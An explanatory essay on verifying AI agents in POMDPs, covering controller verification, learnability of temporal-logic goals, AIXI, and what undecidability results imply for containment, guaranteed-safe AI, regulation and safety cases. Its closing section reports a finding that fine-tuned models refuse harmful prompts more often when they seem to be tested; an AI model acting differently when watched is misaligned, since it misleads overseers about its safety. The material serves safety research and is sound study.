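The undecidability theorems concern the search for a good policy and the worst case over all policies. An engineer who already has an agent may only want to know how it will behave. If the agent is a finite-state controller and its world is a known finite POMDP, an algorithm can calculate the agent's probability of failure exactly, even over an endless run.

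### A machine that wears out

Suppose a controller runs a machine that has to finish a job. At each step, the controller can make the machine work or rest. Working finishes the job with probability 0.2. If the machine is sound, working also leaves it worn with probability 0.1. If it is worn, working causes an accident with probability 0.5. Otherwise nothing changes. Resting makes the machine sound again. The machine starts sound, and the controller can't see whether it is worn.

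A controller that alternates "work, rest" never has an accident, because it never works twice in a row. It finishes the job with probability 1, after nine steps on average.

For a controller that repeats "work, work, rest", let $x$ be the probability of an accident at the start of a cycle. Let $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities just before the second "work", when the machine is sound and when it is worn. Then

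$$x = 0.7y + 0.1z, \qquad y = 0.8x, \qquad z = 0.5 + 0.3x$$

In the third equation, a worn machine has an accident with probability 0.5, finishes the job with probability 0.2, and otherwise gets its rest and starts a new cycle. Substituting gives $x = 0.59x + 0.05$, so

$$x = \frac{0.05}{0.41} \approx 0.12$$

This controller's runs last less than six steps on average, but about one in eight ends in an accident.

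The same method works for every finite-state controller, with one unknown for each combination of a state and a memory value. The controller fixes every choice, so the equations contain no maximum and are linear, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time. They may have several solutions, of which the smallest nonnegative one is correct. For example, a controller that always rests gives $x = x$, which every number satisfies, so the correct answer is 0.

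An engineer can also leave some of the controller's probabilities open. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, showed that finding suitable values for them is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain, a random process without choices. For example, a controller without memory that works with probability $q$ at each step, and otherwise rests, has an accident with probability

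$$\frac{5q}{20 + q}$$

for every $q$ above 0. To keep this below 1%, $q$ must be below about 0.04. At $q = 1$ the controller always works, and the risk is 5/21, or about 24%, which is also the worst that any policy can do.

### Neural networks without memory

To use these equations, we only need to know what the agent does in each situation, so the agent can also be a neural network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to language models that see the full state and keep no memory. The paper's tool describes the current state in a prompt, reads an action from the model's output, and adds the states that action could lead to to a Markov chain. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left, then passes the chain to Storm, which computes the probability of failure.

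One of their tests was Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross a 4-by-4 grid of ice without falling into a hole. It moves in the chosen direction with probability of only about 1/3 and otherwise slips sideways. Gross and colleagues compared five small open language models with a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Probability of falling in | States reached | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
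| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 |

Mistral's policy gets a perfect score for staying out of the water, but it does so by never getting to the goal. It reaches only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start. A verifier therefore has to check whether a policy completes the task as well as whether it meets the safety requirement.

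The results are exact only for the specific combination of model, prompt and the program that reads the model's answer. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action. Waiting for the language model took most of the time. With DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before it answers, 17 states took more than four hours.

In a later experiment, reported in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, and the model checker Storm checked each network. In one run, the language model corrected its network using a list of optimal actions. The network then matched 98.4% of the list but no longer met its safety requirement for a fuel reserve. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this. A high score on individual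 decisions doesn't guarantee safety, because a few wrong actions may cause a failure.

### Extracting a controller from a recurrent network

An agent in a POMDP usually needs memory. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of numbers, which it updates after every observation. On a real computer each number has finite precision, so the network is a finite-state controller. With 64 numbers of 32 bits each, it has $2^{2048}$ possible memory states, or about $10^{616}$.

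*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes how to extract a much smaller controller. A second network learns to compress the memory into a few units and then reconstruct it. As *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains, each unit can only take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, so $B$ units can hold at most $3^B$ memory values, which is 9 for two units and 59,049 for ten. Compressing the observations in the same way gives a finite table of memory values, observations and actions. In two test environments where the correct table was known, the method recovered it.

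Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this method in a loop. They train a recurrent network, extract a controller and check it against the POMDP. If it fails, they change the amount of memory in the controller or retrain the network on the situations that caused the failure. If a controller passes, the guarantee is exact, but the loop may never find one that does, since no algorithm can find a good policy for every POMDP.

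The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller, because the original network may act differently in rare situations. An engineer who needs the guarantee should install the controller and discard the network.

### Language models with a bounded context

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its context window limits how many it can process at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic language model with such a limit is equivalent to a finite automaton. If the model samples tokens at random, the result is a finite Markov chain, as *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows.

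In principle, an algorithm could therefore calculate how such an agent behaves in a known finite world. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens allow about $10^{4699}$ different full contexts. The verifier only has to consider the contexts the agent can reach, but the number of these can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Most agents also need a way to handle text that no longer fits in the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show that the choice of method determines what the whole system can compute:

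- If the system replaces old text with a summary that fits in the window, it still has only a fixed amount of memory. It can't even check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal.
- The system can instead keep the whole text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the front of the queue, and the system removes the first token and adds the model's new token at the end. The memory is then proportional to the length of the original text. A window of two tokens is enough to carry out any computation that fits in this much memory.
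- If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system can run any program.

Letting the model add two tokens for each one it removes is enough to move a system from the second group to the third, because the queue can then grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes a system of this kind that uses 2,027 rules and 262 symbols and can run any program.

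Claims about whether language models are "Turing-complete", meaning able to run any program, often differ because they assume different things about memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and number of parameters fixed but requires a context window long enough for the computation. Cui and colleagues object that this describes a family of models, with a larger one for each longer task. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove that a single model with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, however long it reasons. They also prove that an agent built from such models, with a memory and simple tools, can run any program.

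### Agents with unlimited memory

Once an agent can run any program, no algorithm can predict its behaviour in every case, even in a trivial world. Suppose the agent sees everything and can only wait or press a button that causes harm. It can run any program in its external memory, one instruction per time step, waiting while the program runs and pressing the button if the program halts. The agent then causes harm exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a given agent ever causes harm would solve the halting problem.

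Unlike in the earlier theorems, the world here is deterministic and fully observable, and there is only one policy, but that policy can be any program.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a physical agent, because every disk is finite. A verifier could run a deterministic agent in this world until its entire memory returned to an earlier state, and then know that it would repeat itself forever. But a one-gigabyte disk has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, so the repetition might take far too long to appear. It is more practical to restrict the agent in advance with a runtime filter that blocks the button, so that nobody needs to analyse the program.

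### What tests can show about an endless run

So far we have assumed that the verifier knows the world's transition probabilities. Suppose the machine that wears out gets a new job whenever it finishes one, and nobody knows whether resting always repairs it. If it does, the "work, rest" controller is safe forever. If resting fails even once in a billion times, the machine will eventually work while worn, and over an endless run an accident is certain.

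No test can rule out the second possibility. A machine that fails with probability $1/n$ at each step gets through a test of $n$ steps without failing with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 0.37$$

In that case, the test looks the same as it would for a machine that never fails. A longer test would detect this failure rate, but not an even smaller one.

A successful test supports a strong guarantee only for a period much shorter than the test. If a machine completes a million independent steps without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three per million steps. At that rate, the probability of a failure would be about 3% in the next 10,000 steps and 95% in the next million.

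### Which goals an agent can learn

An agent that learns has the same problem, because it has to choose a policy from a finite amount of experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined which goals allow a guarantee. They considered goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always upright" is a goal for balancing a pole, and "eventually at the goal" is one for driving a car up a hill.

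The criterion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. It must do this in every finite environment. The number of samples may depend only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and may grow no faster than a polynomial.

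Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always clear whether a run has met the goal. An agent can learn to stay upright for 100 steps, but no algorithm can guarantee in every environment that it learns to stay upright forever or to reach a goal eventually.

To see why, imagine an agent in a room with two buttons, one of which it presses at each step. One button takes it to the goal with probability $p$, the other drops it into a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which. For any $p > 0$, it reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the right button, and never reaches it if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

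After $N$ presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is $(1-p)^N$. The agent then has no evidence and can only guess, so in at least one of the two possible rooms it is wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of presses is always enough.

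The proof for other goals uses the same room with different labels. If no fixed number of steps settles whether the goal is met, some run repeats a loop forever, and its outcome could still change after any number of repetitions. For "always upright", the pole stays upright throughout this run but could still fall after each repetition. In Yang and colleagues' proof, the room represents the loop, and one of its two exits represents a change of outcome.

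The theorem holds even though the agent sees the true state at every step, and even if it also has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

### Ways to make learning possible

The simplest remedy is to set a deadline, and another is to find out more about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that gives a guarantee if the user supplies a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. If that bound is 0.001 and an action has not produced a particular result in 3,000 tries, the agent can rule that result out with about 95% confidence. The agent can therefore learn which transitions exist. More samples then improve the estimates of their probabilities, and if the agent can observe the state,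 small errors in these estimates cause only small errors in the value.

This remedy isn't enough when the state is hidden. The game with checks and trials has the same possible transitions for $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.500001$, and none of them is rare, but its value jumps from 1/2 to 1. So no fixed amount of data is enough to estimate the value for every $x$.

A third approach is to discount the future within the logic, so that meeting a goal later counts for less. According to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), small changes in the transition probabilities then have little effect on the value, and PAC learning needs no further assumptions. In the room with two buttons, suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and $p$ is one in a million. Reaching the goal is then worth less than 0.0001 at the start, so an agent that picks the wrong button loses almost nothing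 by this measure. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving almost no weight to events that far in the future, including disasters.

Some learning methods instead replace the LTL goal with rewards that depend on a parameter. The best policy for these rewards becomes correct for the original goal as the parameter approaches a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls these rewards proxies for the true goal, because the learner can never reach the limit.

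An algorithm can also report how good its policy is without promising a particular accuracy. Yang and colleagues mention a method that returns a policy and an error bound when its time runs out. In the worst case, the bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Missing data and missing algorithms

Yang and colleagues count only samples and place no limit on computation. Even a learner that could solve the halting problem would still have to guess in the room with two buttons. In the undecidability theorems for POMDPs, the planner already knows every probability exactly, so more data wouldn't help. For the task of reaching a target without a deadline, the two obstacles combine as follows:

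| | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the state | an algorithm computes the best probability in polynomial time | no fixed amount of data is always enough |
| State is hidden | no algorithm can approximate the best probability for every model | both obstacles apply |

An agent that has a deadline and sees the state can learn a nearly optimal policy from a limited amount of data. If the state is hidden but the probabilities are known, a deadline makes planning decidable, though the computation may still take far too long.

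### AIXI, an ideal learner that no computer can run

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program can generate. It gives each one a positive prior weight, with larger weights for environments that have shorter programs. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, usually with discounting. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of a proposed measure of machine intelligence, and notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

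*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. We can build an environment that runs the same program and gives no reward as long as the agent's actions match the program's output. If the agent ever does something else, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This environment is a program, so AIXI gives it some prior weight $w > 0$.

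In this environment, AIXI always acts as predicted and receives no reward. It learns to predict the rewards for its own behaviour, so the future reward it expects falls towards 0. But it would expect a reward of at least $w$ (on a scale where the maximum is 1) from acting differently, because this environment remains consistent with everything it has seen. Once the reward it expects from acting as predicted falls below $w$, AIXI must act differently, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its actions.

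*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes two senses in which an algorithm might approximate AIXI. A quantity is estimable if an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy we specify. It is limit-computable if an algorithm produces a series of answers that converge to it, though we may never know how close the current answer is. The discounted value of a POMDP is estimable, while the reachability value is only limit-computable.

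Leike and Hutter show that if the environment is a known program that never stops producing observations and rewards, an algorithm can compute a policy whose discounted reward is within any given $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof ignores rewards in the distant future, as with discounted POMDPs. An exactly optimal policy is only limit-computable in general, because the algorithm may have to decide whether two actions are equally good.

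AIXI's uncertainty makes the problem harder because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output, and no algorithm can always tell which. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The second gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing output. If AIXI's prior gives this environment enough weight, any agent that comes within 1/9 of the best value must choose the second action if and only if the program halts. A deadline makes the problem computable for a POMDP but not for AIXI, because the agent here needs to plan only one step beyond the choice. The result depends on the programming language used to define the prior, and Leike and Hutter prove it only for some languages.

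They also found a flaw in the original definition of AIXI for an endless future, which counts only rewards from runs that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while a second gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. An agent that follows this definition chooses the second action. For some programming languages, even an approximately optimal version of this agent is not limit-computable.

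Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward the agent receives, even if the environment ends afterwards. With this change, an approximately optimal AIXI is limit-computable for every programming language. A computer could therefore run a program whose choices eventually become nearly as good as AIXI's, but an observer would have no general way to tell when that happens. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, shows that an algorithm can approximate certain related value functions from below, but notes that this doesn't directly improve the result for AIXI.

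## What the theorems imply for claims about AI safety

Some writers conclude from undecidability results that nobody can guarantee the safety of a capable AI agent. For POMDPs, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable agent acts on incomplete information and has no fixed end date.
2. Choosing its actions is therefore infinite-horizon planning in a POMDP.
3. No algorithm can solve this planning problem for every POMDP.
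4. So nobody can guarantee that the agent is safe.

The first three statements are more or less true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### A hard class can contain easy cases

The episodic Tiger problem is also an infinite-horizon POMDP, and a few lines of argument were enough to find its value. To show that a type of task is undecidable, we have to translate a known undecidable problem into that type of task. Describing an agent's task as a POMDP instead translates the task into a POMDP, which shows only that the task is no harder than POMDPs in general. It may be much easier.

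If an agent accepts any request, a user could give it one of the automata from the proofs and ask whether a good plan exists. The agent can't answer every such request correctly, but it can say that it doesn't know, which does no harm.

The theorem also allows proofs about a particular system. For example, the controller that alternates "work, rest" provably never has an accident, because it never works twice in a row. A designer who can't prove one system safe can build a different one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that there can be no general guarantee that AI systems act as people intend. But it describes the computational limits as general worst-case results and accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

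*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. This argument again applies a result about a whole class of systems to every member of the class. For example, a laptop can run any program, but we can still predict what its calculator will show for 2 + 2.

A regulator has less choice than a designer, because it has to judge whatever developers submit. No algorithm could correctly classify every possible submission as safe or unsafe. The regulator could instead require developers to supply a proof of safety that a computer can check, and reject any system without one. It would then reject some safe systems because nobody had found a proof for them.

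### An adequate policy may be enough

The theorems concern the best value that any policy can achieve, but an engineer usually needs only a policy that is good enough. If some policy succeeds with probability above 0.9, a search will eventually find one. If the search has found nothing after a month, the engineer can abandon the project without knowing whether such a policy exists.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains that the Storm model checker's programming interface has no regular checking command for POMDPs because the problem is undecidable. Users instead explore part of the belief MDP, using algorithms that search for good policies or prove bounds.

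When the goal is to avoid harm, an algorithm can get close to the lowest possible risk. But this doesn't help if an attacker or a fault might control the agent, because safety then depends on the worst policy.

### Why a finite world doesn't help

The undecidability theorem for POMDPs already assumes finitely many states, actions and observations, and nine states are enough. The common reply that undecidability results concern infinite machines, while the real world is finite, therefore fails here. Only the time horizon is unbounded, so there is no limit on the length of the plans that an algorithm has to compare.

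The planning problem remains undecidable if we assume only that the agent's memory is finite, because finite-state controllers can get arbitrarily close to the best reachability value. To make it decidable, we need a specific limit on time or memory, or a restricted class of models.

Two papers on AI agents also find that limits make safety decidable, but they differ on how much computation it takes to decide. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that safety is undecidable for a language model coupled to a general computer. With limits on context, values and running time, it becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a verifier can decide any agent's safety up to a finite horizon in randomised polynomial time.

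The difference probably arises because one paper limits the agent's running time and the other limits its memory. Simulating an agent for 1,000 steps takes little compute, and repeating the simulation gives an estimate of its risk. But an agent with just 40 bits of memory can go through about a trillion different memory states before it repeats one, so a memory limit can leave far more to check than a short time limit does.

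### A proof covers only the model

Suppose a company proves that its office agent never sends customer data outside the firm. The proof covers the channels in the model, such as email and file sharing. If the designers forgot that calendar invitations go to outside guests, the agent can leak data through an invitation even though the proof is valid.

This problem would remain even if every POMDP were easy to solve, and no theorem about planning can fix it. For an agent that acts in an office or on the internet, it probably limits what a proof can guarantee more seriously than undecidability does.

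### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known impossibility argument in AI safety uses the halting problem rather than POMDPs. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a machine that can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it when its program would harm humans and otherwise lets it act. Their proof uses the same construction as the earlier example of an agent that runs a program and then presses a harmful button.

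The words "allows it to act otherwise" in the definition require a strategy to let every harmless program run. A strategy that always blocks the machine prevents all harm but fails this requirement. So does one that allows only programs with a proof of harmlessness, because it blocks some harmless programs too. The theorem rules out a strategy that sorts programs perfectly, but not a cautious filter that blocks some harmless ones.

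*Superintelligence cannot be contained* claimed in its 2016 preprint that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits this to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small, though never zero, error rate. That concession is hard to apply, because an error rate is an average over many programs and may reveal little about the one program somebody wants to switch on.

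Computability theory doesn't determine whether a verifiable program could also be a superintelligence, which remains an open engineering question. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricting the class of programs because they expect a superintelligence to need a Turing-complete language and input from the whole world. But people write simple, verifiable programs in Turing-complete languages every day.

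They also compare the task to finding "busy beavers", the Turing machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. In 2021, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five states would ever halt. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and whether one known six-state machine halts depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz conjecture in number theory.

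### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of theorems and conjectures that might limit AI, sorted into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The list includes Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems, but not the undecidability of planning in POMDPs. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't.

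They point out the limits of the weaker entries. For instance, they note that one proof that humans can't control a superior intelligence covers only explicit control, where the system takes each order literally. They add that the proof applies equally to a person's control over another person or over themselves.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They rule out the 100% guarantee because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second reason is much stronger, because within a correct model a shield does make harm impossible, and deduction is enough to prove it.

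The missing theorem qualifies their optimism about probabilistic guarantees, because for POMDPs without a deadline, asking for a probability instead of certainty can turn a decidable question into an undecidable one.

### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that Rice's theorem prevents anyone from deciding whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stresses that this limit concerns arbitrary AIs. A designer can start from a finite set of components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives infinitely many systems with that property.

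The qualification about preserving the property matters because Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, if two machines share a circuit and each draws 60% of the current the circuit can carry, either machine is safe by itself, but running both overloads the circuit.

Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI system be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. Halting is no longer guaranteed when a programmer turns the network into an agent by running it in a loop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the loop to end. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. The counter is safer, since the penalty works only if the agent pursues the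 objective it was given, which is part of what the verifier wants to establish.

The question can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, if there is no limit on their inputs. Suppose a program reads a number $n$, runs a second program for $n$ steps, and outputs "harm" if the second program has halted by then. The first program halts on every input, but it outputs "harm" for some $n$ if and only if the second program ever halts. The question is decidable for the network above because it has only finitely many possible inputs.

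Even when the number of cases is finite, checking them all may take too long. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number to something like $2^{80}$. One computer checking a billion cases per second would need about 38 million years to get through that many. They also make clear that a system that halts isn't necessarily aligned, although halting makes its alignment decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a verifier can check one fixed finite system, but no single algorithm can check every finite system. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. The theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of those structures. If the hardware's memory has a known limit, only finitely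 many configurations are possible, and the obstacle is the time it takes to check them.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for systems that rewrite their own code. No algorithm can always predict whether a certified system's next version will still be safe. The designer can require the system to stop and wait for a new proof before each change, which he lists as a possible form of containment. This requirement would slow the system down and may block safe changes.

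He also proves that any verifier that checks only a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs can wrongly approve a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. A verifier that analyses the code can rule out some bad behaviour on every input. For example, if a program contains no instruction that deletes files and can't change itself or call other programs, it never deletes files.

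### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to build on proofs of this kind using three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, the burden of showing that an AI is safe should fall on its developers, as it does for other safety-critical systems.

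Undecidability means that no verifier can succeed for every safe system. It doesn't refute this programme, because the verifier only has to succeed for the system the developers want to use. If the world model is a POMDP without a deadline, the developers would do better to verify one finite-state controller than to seek a proof that covers every policy. They could also choose a model from a decidable class.

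Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay on formal verification that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that we can't model the most important threats well enough. In a biological laboratory, for example, the model would have to predict what a new molecule does in the human body. The objection is hard to answer for an agent with access to the whole internet, but much weaker for a system with a narrow task, such as controlling a lift, where engineers already have good models.

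### Limits on autonomous action

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take without human intervention. Current rules often use the amount of training computation, which he considers a poor measure for agents that do much of their reasoning after training. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it.

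Osogami reports in an appendix that POMDP planning is undecidable, but his case for the limit doesn't depend on that result. He argues mainly that nobody can define or observe the full state of an open-ended environment, whereas an agent's actions are easy to record. The limit still acts as a deadline, and planning with a deadline is decidable.

Safety through step $T-1$ does not guarantee safety at step $T$. For example, someone who enters five digits of a six-digit launch code has done nothing harmful yet, but entering the sixth could trigger a launch. Testing every sequence of actions is also impossible in practice, since even ten types of action give $10^{20}$ sequences of length 20.

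The evidence covers starting conditions that would normally occur without the agent. If a supervisor merely approves the work so far and restarts the count when the agent reaches its limit, the agent continues from conditions that its own earlier actions created. The supervisor would have to check that those conditions are normal, much as the robot in the earlier example had to return to its charger after each block of steps. Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point and says he has no solution for agents that happen to work together without coordinating.

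The table shows what each argument rests on.

| Work | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | total containment of a superintelligence is impossible | halting problem |
| Brcic and Yampolskiy | no 100% guarantees, but probabilistic ones | many theorems, chiefly Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's |
| Melo and colleagues | systems that always halt make alignment decidable | Rice's theorem and the halting problem |
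| Gumbau Mezquita | no universal verifier, even for finite systems | Rice's, Gödel's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | developers can aim for proofs about chosen systems | formal verification, not an impossibility theorem |
| Osogami | regulators should limit autonomous action | unobservable states and evidence from shorter sequences |

None of these arguments depends on the POMDP theorem. The theorems about programs concern an agent whose code may be arbitrarily complicated, while the POMDP theorem concerns the search for a policy in a world the agent can't fully see. A remedy for one difficulty may therefore do nothing for the other. For example, better sensors can make planning easy, but they don't help anyone predict what an arbitrary program will do.

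### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a robot that tries to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the preference that determines it. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game reduces to a POMDP in which only the human's preference is hidden.

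Suppose a robot can serve a human either tea or coffee, but only once. The human is equally likely to prefer either drink, and at each step looks towards the preferred one with probability 0.85. This is the episodic Tiger problem with drinks in place of doors, so success is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

The original assistance game uses discounted reward, so an algorithm can approximate its value. If we instead ask for the probability of ever reaching an outcome the human wants, no algorithm can approximate it for all POMDPs. But assistance games with finitely many states, actions and preferences are posterior-deterministic. A robot that knew the human's preference would always know the full state, because the preference never changes and the robot observes everything else. An algorithm can therefore approximate this probability for these games too.

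If we don't know how likely each preference is but can model how the human behaves under each, we can treat each preference as a separate environment in a multiple-environment MDP. An algorithm can then decide whether the robot can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whichever preference the human has.

Even with these results, the computation remains large. If the human also plans how best to inform the robot, each action in the POMDP must include a rule that assigns a human action to each possible preference. With ten preferences and three human actions, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such rules, and the planner has to evaluate each rule with every robot action.

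The positive result also depends on the human's preference staying fixed. Suppose the robot's actions can change what the human wants, at random and without any sign, as a recommendation system might change its users' tastes. We can then encode each state of a probabilistic automaton as a preference and each letter as an action. The robot succeeds if it stops when the human's preference corresponds to an accepting state. Every blind POMDP is a game of this kind, so no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of success for all such games.

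Hiding part of the physical world has the same effect. If only one preference is possible and everyone knows it, an assistance game with a hidden world state is an ordinary POMDP.

The list of preferences has to be right as well. If the human wants juice and the model contains only tea and coffee, the robot may become almost certain of the wrong answer, even though the algorithm's result would be correct for the model.

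### Safety cases

In 2026, developers of the most capable AI systems don't offer proofs of safety. The usual alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines the foundations of such cases, refers to a template for a "cyber inability argument". This type of argument is meant to show, mainly with evidence from tests, that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

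Undecidability is no obstacle to an inability argument, because the argument doesn't depend on predicting an endless run. But it fails once a model has the capability in question, and it depends on tests that accurately measure what the model can do. Arguments about a model's behaviour face the further problem that the model may act differently when tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after being fine-tuned on texts that describe evaluation procedures. This suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can make it look safer than it is.
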